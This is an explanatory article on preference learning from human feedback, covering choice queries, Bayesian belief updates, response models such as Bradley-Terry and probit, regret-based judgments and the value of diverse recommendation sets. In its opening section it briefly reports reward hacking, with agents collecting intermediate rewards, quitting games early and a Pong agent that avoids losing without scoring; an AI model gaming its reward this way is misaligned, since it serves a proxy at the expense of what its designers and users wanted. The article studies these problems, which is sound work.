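# Choosing diverse query sets in preference learning from human feedback

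## What it means to learn preferences by asking

Preference learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a person's choices to estimate what they want. The choices may be between cars in an online shop, short clips of a robot moving, or two answers from a chatbot. The system shows a few options, the person picks the one they like best, and the system adjusts its estimate before the next question.

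In a *choice query*, the system shows a person k options and asks which one they prefer. A choice query with k = 2 is a comparison. The k options form the *query set*, and they come from a *candidate pool*, which contains every option the system could have shown. Much of the research in this field is about how to pick the query set from the pool.

### Why designers ask for comparisons

Instead of asking people what they want, a designer can write the goal as a formula. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to behaviour, and a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. But many goals are hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer would struggle to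 find a function of the robot's sensor readings that rewards a well-scrambled egg, and a simple stand-in will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collect intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

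People can sometimes show the system what to do, but Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that an expert may recognise good behaviour in a complex robot without being able to produce it. Demonstrations can also mislead. People generally want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, according to research that Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) cite in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*.

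Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested how well a learning algorithm did with each format, using a simulated judge that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on Atari games. So the main reason to use comparisons is that people find them easier. Similarly, for text, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

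All of this assumes that the person has fixed preferences to discover. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) concede in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that people often construct their preferences while deciding. They keep the assumption as a "methodological convenience", which seems the right way to treat it.

### Why the choice of question matters

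Bıyık and colleagues observe that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. Ten comparisons with error-free answers can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible accounts of what someone wants, and only if every question splits the remaining accounts in half. A question whose answer is already certain takes the person's time without ruling out any accounts.

How scarce are the answers in practice? In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. The simulated robotics tasks used 700 such comparisons and the Atari games 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A paid contractor will put up with that, but a shopper will not. Viappiani and Boutilier mention an older decision-support method that, by their count, needs 520 questions to choose among 20 cameras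 on 10 criteria. (Comparing every pair of cameras on every criterion would take more still.)

How much the scarcity of answers matters depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25 and the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36, and concluded that further savings on answers were already bringing diminishing returns. They priced the answers at the US minimum wage, for a job that almost anyone can do. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each answer may need expert knowledge and careful judgment. The number of answers used in training has also grown with the models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma language models with fewer than 20,000 answers and matched the performance of standard training on 200,000. Their algorithm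 changed several things at once, including how the model learned from each answer, so the tenfold saving does not measure the value of better questions alone.

### Utility, reward and three vocabularies

Write φ₁(x), …, φₙ(x) for the measurable features of an option x, such as a car's fuel economy and engine power. The simplest model of what a person wants is a weighted sum:

u(x; w) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

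Here u is the *utility* of the option, and the weights w represent how much the person cares about each feature. Once the features are fixed, learning someone's preferences means learning w. Choices can reveal only differences in utility, because adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change how the options compare.

The weighted sum is convenient but can be too rigid. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot playing a mini-golf game with eight targets, which the person may rank in any order. A weighted sum needs a separate feature for each target, such as the distance to it, while a more flexible function needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

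Three research traditions study how to learn preferences by asking, and each deals with a different kind of option. In *product recommendation and utility elicitation*, an option is an item to buy or rent. In *preference-based robot and reinforcement learning*, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to two independent papers from 2011, it is a piece of behaviour. In the *training of language models on human comparisons*, it is a response to a prompt.

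The robotics tradition needs a few more terms. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is what it does there. A *trajectory* τ is one recorded run of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in every state, possibly by giving probabilities to several actions. One policy can produce many different trajectories, because both the policy and the world may involve chance. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and the return of a trajectory adds these numbers up:

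R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return over the trajectories it might produce. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then so is the return, with each feature added up along the trajectory. The notation u(x; w) applies to both cars and trajectories.

Language models fit the same scheme. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods consider each prompt on its own, so a trajectory has a single step. The features come from inside the model. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 4,096 of them, while roboticists often choose a few by hand, such as a car's average speed and its distance to the nearest other car.

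### The loop, step by step

1. **Hold a belief.** The *belief* is a probability distribution P(w) over the weights the person might have.
2. **Choose a query set** S from the candidate pool.
3. **Get an answer** r, the option the person picks from S.
4. **Update the belief** by Bayes' rule: P(w | r) = P(r | S, w) P(w) / P(r). The term P(r | S, w) is the *response model*, the assumed probability of each answer from a person with weights w. P(r) is the average of that probability over the current belief.
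5. **Ask again, or stop** and recommend the option with the highest expected utility under the updated belief.

In a simple example, three cars are each scored from 0 to 1 on fuel economy and engine power, and the buyer has one of two possible utility functions. An economy-minded buyer gives economy a weight of 0.8 and power a weight of 0.2, while a power-minded buyer does the reverse. The system starts with a probability of 0.6 that the buyer is economy-minded and 0.4 that the buyer is power-minded.

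| Car | Economy, power | Utility if economy-minded | Utility if power-minded | Expected utility before asking | Expected utility after the person picks the sports car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Sports car | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Saloon | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before any question the saloon is the best recommendation, by a hair, although neither buyer would put it first. Now the system asks the person to compare the hatchback with the sports car. Assume that people pick the car they really prefer nine times out of ten. The person picks the sports car. An economy-minded buyer would do that with probability 0.1 and a power-minded one with probability 0.9, so

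P(power-minded | sports car) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

The sports car becomes the best recommendation, with an expected utility of 0.73. The answer would also have helped if the person had picked the hatchback. The probability of an economy-minded buyer would have risen to 0.93, and the hatchback would have become the best recommendation, also with an expected utility of 0.73.

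A bad question, by contrast, would pair the saloon with a second saloon that is slightly worse on both features. Both buyers would pick the better saloon with probability 0.9, so the two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and the belief stays at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the person answers.

Real systems have far more than two candidates for w, so the update rarely has a simple formula. Wilson and colleagues approximate the belief with a large set of random samples. Instead of using Bayes' rule, Christiano and colleagues train several neural networks on the same answers and use disagreement between them as a rough measure of uncertainty. Viappiani and Boutilier also study a version without probabilities, in which each answer rules out every w that contradicts it. In the example above, one click on the sports car would permanently rule out the economy-minded buyer, even if the click was a mistake.

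The last step of the loop is different when the system has to act. Christiano and colleagues train the agent on the current reward estimate while people are still answering, and take clips for the next comparisons from its newest behaviour, so the candidate pool changes during learning. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between *offline* training on a fixed set of comparisons and *online* training that gathers more during training.

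### Three things called diversity

Researchers often recommend "diverse" questions, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

*Diversity within a query set* concerns the options in a single question. Viappiani and Boutilier define it relative to the belief, calling a set diverse if its options are highly preferred under a wide range of likely utility functions. The hatchback and the sports car form a diverse pair because each is the favourite of one possible buyer.

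*Diversity across a batch* concerns questions that are sent out together, before any of them is answered. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes methods that generate questions in batches, because computing the best next question after every answer can be very slow. The risk is that the questions in a batch repeat each other. For example, ten questions that each compare an economical car with a powerful one may all look excellent under the current belief, but after the first few answers the rest would add little.

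*Feature diversity* is how much the options differ in their attributes, regardless of anyone's preferences. Some recommender systems use it to vary their suggestions, but it can be a very poor guide to choosing questions. If neither possible buyer cares about colour, asking the user to choose between a red saloon and a blue one won't help identify which buyer the user is. Two cars that differ in only one small respect can make a very good question if the user's preference about that respect is what is uncertain.

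### Showing good options or asking good questions

In many applications, the same set of options serves as both a question about the user's preferences and a recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, discuss a shopping tool called Critique Shop, which displays several products at once. Each click updates the system's model of the customer and might also lead to a purchase. The customer can leave at any moment, so showing only informative but unappealing products risks losing a sale.

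The two jobs seem to conflict. To please the customer now, the system should show cars that score well under its current belief. It could show two nearly identical saloons, each with an expected utility of about 0.60, but it would learn nothing from the answer. To learn something, it should show the hatchback and the sports car, whose expected utilities are only 0.59 and 0.56. This looks like the familiar trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and one might expect a designer to need a rule for balancing the two.

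But 0.59 and 0.56 are the cars' values when each is offered alone. A customer who sees both can choose between them, and for every possible buyer, one of the two is a better fit than any saloon.

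## Models of how people choose

How much customers gain from a choice of two cars depends on whether they pick the one that suits them. People sometimes misjudge, get distracted or click on the wrong thing. The response model is the learner's assumption about how often these mistakes happen. The learner needs it to apply Bayes' rule and to predict which option a person will take from a set.

### Four response models

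Under *noiseless choice*, the person always picks the option with the highest utility. Picking x from k options then gives k − 1 inequalities, u(x; w) ≥ u(y; w), one for each rejected option y. The learner permanently discards every w that violates any of them and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The *constant noise* model allows for slips. Each inferior option has the same small probability β, and the best option gets the rest:

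P(best option | S, w) = 1 − (k − 1)β, where β < 1/k

The car example assumed this model with β = 0.1. The belief can now recover from a buyer's mistake, but the model makes mistakes equally likely however large the gap in utility. A buyer is as likely to choose wrongly between cars with utilities of 0.76 and 0.42 as between cars with utilities of 0.60 and 0.59, which is hard to believe.

In the *logistic* model, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows:

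P(x | S, w) = exp(γu(x; w)) / Σ exp(γu(y; w)), summing over every y in S

Here γ is the rationality parameter. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor, which unfortunately has the same letter.) For a comparison, the formula depends only on the difference in utility:

P(x over y | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)]))

This model is called Bradley-Terry, Luce-Shepard, Boltzmann or conditional logit, depending on the field. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that a person chooses the worse option about 27% of the time when the utility gap is 1/γ, since 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and less than 1% of the time when the gap is 5/γ. A gap of 2/γ gives an error rate of 12%. So 1/γ is roughly the smallest difference that the person notices with any reliability. At γ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as γ approaches infinity the choices become noiseless. Researchers cannot estimate γ separately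 from the size of the weights using the answers alone, because doubling every weight and halving γ leaves all the probabilities the same. Many therefore set γ to 1 and let the size of the weights reflect how noisy the choices are.

Wilson and colleagues use the *probit* model. They suppose that the person compares two trajectories with an error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the true difference in the person's evaluation is Δ, then

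P(x over y) = Φ(Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their Δ is not a difference in reward. It measures how much closer one trajectory is than the other to what the expert's own policy would have done from the same starting point. The expert in their experiments was a program that answered according to this model, so the experiments don't test whether people behave this way.

The table applies all four models to the cars. The learner starts with a probability of 0.4 that the buyer is power-minded, and the buyer then picks the sports car. The value of σ makes the probit and logistic models agree at a gap of 0.2.

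| Response model | Probability of power-minded after sports car beats hatchback | Probability of power-minded after sports car beats saloon |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 1 | 1 |
| Constant noise, β = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Logistic, γ = 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Probit, σ = 0.325 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Under the first two models, the two questions are equally good. Under the other two, the system learns less from the saloon question, because each buyer finds the saloon and the sports car closer in utility and so makes more mistakes. The response model therefore affects which question the system should ask, as well as what it concludes from the answer.

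The logistic and probit models are almost interchangeable for small gaps, but at a gap of 1 the logistic model puts the probability of a mistake at 0.7% and the matched probit model at only 0.1%. One careless click therefore distorts a probit learner's estimates more. A designer who doesn't want to commit to either model can estimate the curve's shape from the comparisons, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does.

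### Luce's axiom and the duplicate problem

The logistic model satisfies *Luce's choice axiom*, under which the relative probability of picking x rather than y stays the same when other options enter or leave the set. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(γ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)]), which doesn't depend on any other option. Constant noise violates the axiom. With β = 0.1, an economy-minded buyer choosing between the saloon and the sports car picks the saloon nine times as often. If the hatchback, which the buyer likes best, is added, the saloon and the sports car each have probability 0.1, so the ratio falls from nine to one.

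The axiom becomes implausible when two of the options are nearly the same. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, and its best-known version involves buses. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus, so each has probability 1/2. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its colour. The logistic model gives each of the three options probability 1/3, so the probability of taking the car falls, although the traveller has no new reason not to drive.

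The same thing happens with the cars. With γ = 5, the model predicts that an economy-minded buyer will pick the hatchback over the sports car 85% of the time. If the query set contains two identical sports cars, the prediction falls to 73%. With ten, it falls to 35%, so the model predicts that a buyer who wants economy will probably choose a sports car.

This also distorts what the learner infers from a choice, which should not depend on how many identical sports cars are on display. When the buyer picks the sports car from a pair, the probability that they are power-minded rises from 0.40 to 0.80. If there are two identical sports cars and the buyer picks either, it rises only to 0.70, and with ten only to about 0.5, because the model assumes that extra copies make any buyer more likely to pick a sports car. For the same reason, the learner overstates the evidence when the buyer picks the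 hatchback. The probability that the buyer is economy-minded is 0.93 after a choice from a pair, but 0.98 when ten sports cars are on display.

The problem requires a third option, so it can arise only in query sets of three or more, where it is another reason to leave out near-copies. It is worse when the person's options form a continuum, as when someone demonstrates a movement to a robot and could have moved in countless similar ways.

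### Correcting for similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model in which similar options share their probability. For a finite set it is

P(x | S, w) ∝ exp(γu(x; w)) / Σ s(x, y), summing over every y in S, including x itself

The function s measures similarity. It equals 1 when two options have identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart:

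s(x, y) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h determines how close two options must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues set it automatically by fitting a smooth density to the features of a sample of trajectories. If the hatchback is far enough from the two identical sports cars to ignore, each sports car has a similarity sum of 2. Each therefore gets half its usual weight, and the hatchback's probability returns to 85%. When no two options are alike, every sum is 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model.

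To test the model, the researchers asked people recruited online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. In the control group, people chose between one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same routes plus two more on the right, equally long and with the same number of turns. The logistic model predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the corrected model predicts no change. In the second group, 41% went left. With 37 people in that group, this result is enough to reject the logistic prediction but not to show that the corrected one is exactly right. People also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

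The evidence that the correction improves learning is weaker. In simulations, each model learned better when it had also generated the choices, as expected. The researchers then had 12 people guide a robot arm, and checked whether the robot's inferences were consistent across different random samples of alternative movements. On the task of keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, the corrected model was more consistent when the robot learned from a single demonstration and compared it with 100 or fewer alternatives. When the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations, the logistic model was more consistent. Greater consistency doesn't show that a model is more accurate, and the researchers couldn't check accuracy because the true reward in these tasks was unknown.

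The duplicate problem also affects AI systems that choose among options supplied by a program. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) added five paraphrases of one wrong option to a small decision model's options, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 56%. Their basic remedy divides each option's weight by an estimate of how many near-copies it has, much as Bobu and colleagues do. This raised accuracy with five copies from 57% to 74% in a model that scored each option separately. It was not enough in the first model, because the options had already influenced each other's scores inside the network.

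### Letting people answer "about equal"

When people must choose between two options they find equally good, they answer at random, but the learner treats the answer as a preference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) therefore extends the logistic model to include a third answer to comparisons, "About Equal".

Statisticians have had models of ties since the 1960s. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two of them for training language models. The Rao-Kupper model shifts the logistic curve, so that an option needs a clear lead to win:

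P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)] + α))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With α = 1, two equally good options tie 46% of the time. If γ = 5 as well, an economy-minded buyer would pick the hatchback 67% of the time, pick the sports car 6% of the time and call them equal 27% of the time. The odds of picking the hatchback over the sports car are then about 10.6 to 1, up from 5.5 to 1 without the tie option, so this model breaks Luce's axiom. The Davidson model keeps the axiom by making the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' weights, exp(γu(x; w)) and exp(γu(y; w)), which doesn't change the odds between them.

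A choice of x favours every w for which x is better, by any margin, whereas an answer of "about equal" favours the narrow band of w for which the two utilities nearly match. A tie therefore reveals something about the rate at which the person trades one feature for another. But researchers have often lacked the data to use ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling them but had no comparisons that human annotators had marked as ties. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did let people answer "same", but counted it as half a vote for each option, a common workaround that uses a response model in which ties never happen.

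### What people judge a trajectory by

All of these models need a utility. For a trajectory, the usual choice is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge clips by something other than partial return. For example, suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the logistic model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal.

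The alternative is to judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V*(s) for the highest return that the robot can expect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

If the robot starts d steps from the goal, V*(first state) is −d. Two steps towards the goal leave it d − 2 steps away, so the regret is −d − (−2 − (d − 2)) = 0. Two steps away from the goal give a regret of −d − (−2 − (d + 2)) = 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If regret replaces partial return in the logistic model, with γ = 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the robot moving towards the goal 98% of the time.

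When results depend on chance, the definition of regret changes so that it measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket then has high regret, even though its partial return is high.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had first learned the rules of a delivery game. They scored each model by its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the answers people chose. Regret scored 0.57, partial return 0.62 and guessing 0.69. The typical probability given to the real answer was therefore about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return. Regret is the better description, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because no model can score below 0.69 on "same" answers. Knox and colleagues deliberately used a game in which people would struggle to work out the best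 route, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage.

The choice of model also affected how well the learner performed. With roughly 20 to 90 training comparisons, the learner that assumed regret found near-optimal behaviour more often than the one that assumed partial return. With several hundred, both always found it, but the partial-return learner did so only because the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons specifically to help it. With the first round alone, it did worse than a policy that acts at random.

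Under the partial return model, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so collecting more of these comparisons cannot determine the constant. But in a task that ends at a goal, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes a robot avoid the goal forever instead of hurrying to it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a learner infers when people judge by regret but it assumes they judge by partial return. The two formulas have the same form, so the learner still fits the answers, but the number it assigns to each action measures how far that action falls short of the best one, not its reward. These numbers still identify the right actions in the same environment, but they may not in a new one, because they depend on what the robot could do afterwards.

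People's judgments also depend on how the system asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the assumed model, rather than fitting the model to people. When they displayed each clip's regret or partial return, people's answers moved towards the displayed quantity, even though nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the quantities also worked. The training in partial return carried over to a different game, but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired people out. Changing the wording of the question helped only in some settings.

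After people were trained in the partial return model, their answers fitted it more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between these models largely disappear for language models, where a response usually counts as a single step.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

When several people answer, one γ for all of them is a strong assumption. Liu and colleagues describe the standard extension, which gives each annotator j their own rationality parameter:

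P(x over y | annotator j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γⱼ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)]))

At a utility gap of 0.2, an annotator with γⱼ = 5 makes a mistake 27% of the time and one with γⱼ = 20 less than 2% of the time. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the second person's answers, and the system can choose both whom and what to ask. One number per person may be too crude, because someone can be reliable on cooking questions and unreliable on tax law. Liu and colleagues mention models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

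Reliable annotators can also disagree because they want different things. If half of them want economy and half want power, their pooled answers on the hatchback and the sports car will split roughly evenly. A learner with a single utility function will wrongly conclude that people are indifferent between the two cars. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such hidden types of annotator, and that the learner needs rankings of three or more responses.

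### Does the logistic model fit real comparisons?

Under the logistic model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time. The probit model gives a slightly different figure. Both belong to a family of models in which a single ranking underlies the choices and every option has independent noise of the same kind. All models in this family satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two figures, here 70%. If A beat C only 55% of the time, no choice of utilities or curve within the family could fit these results.

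*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this test to choices made by language models, including choices between moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine dataset. In every combination of model and dataset, violations were larger than chance would explain. This matters where language models stand in for human judges, but it doesn't show that human answers fail in the same way.

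*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when a different attribute dominates each comparison. For example, a buyer might choose between two cars on price when they are similar in size, and on size when they aren't. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) mentions earlier research in which comparisons used to rank language models were often intransitive.

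The logistic model is still useful because its formula is simple, it allows for mistakes in people's answers, and it gets the direction of most effects right. But a learner that relies on it can assign high confidence to a wrong conclusion that no number of further queries will correct, because it interprets every new answer using the same faulty formula.

### Mistaking which options the person had

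Even with the right formula, the learner can be wrong about the set S. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

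A learner that is wrong about the available options can update in the wrong direction. Suppose the hatchback has sold out, and the page has replaced it with a muscle car that scores 0.1 on economy and 1.0 on power. An economy-minded buyer takes the sports car because it is more economical than the muscle car, but the learner treats this as a choice of the sports car over the hatchback. With γ = 5, a learner given the real options would lower the probability that the buyer is power-minded from 0.40 to 0.31, while this one raises it to 0.80.

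Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind with a robot that learned from demonstrations on a grid with patches of lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the person lacked the best option and also had options that the robot didn't know about, as in the car example. It was 0.23 when the robot's assumed set included everything the person could do. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the poorest option in the robot's assumed set, and the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava. Most errors were harmless, with a median loss of zero, so a few large losses account for the high average.

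If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other, the expected loss is exactly zero, because each harmful mistake is offset by an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a larger set of options.

Knowing which options a person considered is easier with choice queries than with demonstrations, because the system controls what appears on the screen. The person may still not have looked at everything. Someone who picks the second of ten products may have compared it with the other nine or stopped reading at the third.

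## Why a varied set of recommendations can beat the top few

A shopper who sees both a hatchback and a sports car can choose whichever suits them. To calculate that advantage, the system has to average over the shoppers it might be serving and the choices each might make.

### The value of a set

Viappiani and Boutilier define the *expected utility of selection* (EUS) of a set S as the expected utility of the option that the person picks from it:

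EUS(S) = Σ P(x | S) EU(x | x picked from S), summing over every x in S

P(x | S) is the probability that the person picks x, averaged over the system's belief. The second factor is the expected utility of x after the system updates that belief on the choice. The formula includes this update because a choice is evidence about the person, and the sports car tends to suit the people who pick it.

If the buyer has a 10% chance of making a mistake, they pick the hatchback with probability 0.58 and the sports car with probability 0.42. Each car has an expected utility of 0.73 once the buyer has picked it, so the pair has an EUS of 0.73. The best single car, the saloon, has an expected utility of 0.60.

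There is an easier way to calculate the same number. By Bayes' rule, P(x | S) P(w | x picked from S) equals P(x | S, w) P(w), and substituting this into the definition gives

EUS(S) = Σ P(w) [Σ P(x | S, w) u(x; w)]

where the outer sum runs over the possible people w and the inner one over the options. (If w can vary continuously, the outer sum becomes an integral.) For each possible person, the formula takes the average utility of what they would pick, and then it averages over people. Under noiseless choice everyone picks their favourite, so the inner sum is simply the highest utility in the set:

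EUS(S) = Σ P(w) max u(x; w)

This is the *expected maximum utility*, which Price and Messinger proposed in 2005 for choosing recommendations. For the hatchback and the sports car it is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.78 ≈ 0.77. The rest of this section assumes noiseless choice unless stated otherwise.

### Four laptops and two kinds of buyer

Viappiani and Boutilier borrow an example from Price and Messinger in which a shop has four laptops, scored on battery life and processor speed. The customer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life.

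| Laptop | Battery life, speed | Utility to editor | Utility to traveller | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| D | 1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

Many recommender systems rank options by expected utility and show the first k, a method called *top-k*. With k = 2, the shop would show B and C. An editor would take B and a traveller would take C, each with a utility of 0.6, so the pair is worth 0.6. A and D have the lowest individual scores, but together they are worth 1.0 because each customer gets a perfect match.

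The reversal occurs because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The EUS of a pair averages the larger utility over the possible buyers, so it equals the average of the two expected utilities plus half the expected gap in utility.

| Pair | Average expected utility | Half the expected gap | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5375 | 0.2125 | 0.75 |
| A, C | 0.5375 | 0.2625 | 0.80 |
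| A, D | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.00 |
| B, C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B, D | 0.5375 | 0.2625 | 0.80 |
| C, D | 0.5375 | 0.2125 | 0.75 |

Top-k maximises the first column of numbers and ignores the second. Here the first column hardly varies, so ignoring the second is very costly.

So far, the example has no customer who wants a compromise. Viappiani and Boutilier add one, a balanced user with a weight of 0.52 on battery life and 0.48 on speed, and make all three types equally likely. C is now the best single recommendation and the balanced user's favourite. The best pair is still A and D, because the balanced user would get only slightly more from C (0.552) than from D (0.544). The pair is worth 0.848 (the article prints 0.841, which doesn't match its own utilities). If the shop can show three laptops, adding C raises the value to 0.851.

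The laptops are an extreme case, and choosing the top k options often loses much less value. Another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples has five options, each with two features, and the weight on the first feature is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The top two options have a value of 0.662 as a set, compared with 0.674 for the best pair.

### When the top k is the right set

If people picked at random, they would not benefit from a difference between two options, because they would take the worse one half the time. The EUS of a set would be the average of its options' expected utilities, and the best set of size k would be the top k. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that a system using top-k implicitly assumes random choice. Such a system may still find the best set for people who choose more carefully, but only by luck.

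When choices are neither fully careful nor random, mistakes shrink the second term. For a pair, the gap in this term is multiplied by the probability of picking the better option minus the probability of picking the worse one. With a constant 10% chance of a mistake, this difference is 0.8, so A and D are worth 0.525 + 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.905. Under the logistic model, the ranking in the five-option example changes with the amount of noise. With a rationality parameter of 10, the pair that is best under noiseless choice still comes first. With a parameter of 1, which makes choices very noisy, the top two beat that pair by 0.555 to 0.544.

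Recommending the top k items is also right when the person will use all of them. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that this explains why accuracy and diversity so often seem to conflict. The usual measures of accuracy add up the value of all the recommended items, so they favor the list with the highest individual scores, even when the person will use only one item, such as a film for the evening.

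The main example comes from Harald Steck, a Netflix researcher. A viewer wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. Any romance has a higher expected value than any action film, so a list of only romances has the highest total. The result changes if the viewer watches only the best film on the list and the values of films in the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution, under which most are mediocre and a few are very good. The best of n films then has an expected value proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so the n-th romance adds 0.7/n and the n-th action film adds 0.3/n. On a list of ten, the seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, while an eighth romance would add less than 0.09, so the best list has seven romances and three action films.

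The 70:30 split depends on values following an exponential distribution. If values are instead spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, a few films are enough to get close to that maximum. On long lists, each genre's share is then proportional to the square root of its probability, which gives about 60% romances. If a rare film can be far better than the rest, more films from the likelier genre remain worth adding, and the share of romances can rise well above 70%.

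The best list can even give more space to items people are less likely to want. Peng and colleagues mention that grocery shops give far more space to ice cream than to milk, although customers buy milk more often. Suppose, in their model, that each carton of milk has a 90% chance of satisfying someone who wants milk, and each ice cream has a 50% chance of satisfying someone who wants ice cream. Ice cream should then fill 77% of a long list, because one or two cartons of milk are usually enough for someone who wants milk.

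### Variety of tastes and variety of features

Diversity raises EUS through *coverage of the belief*, which means the set includes something each plausible person likes, with likelier people counting for more. Looking varied is neither necessary nor sufficient for this coverage.

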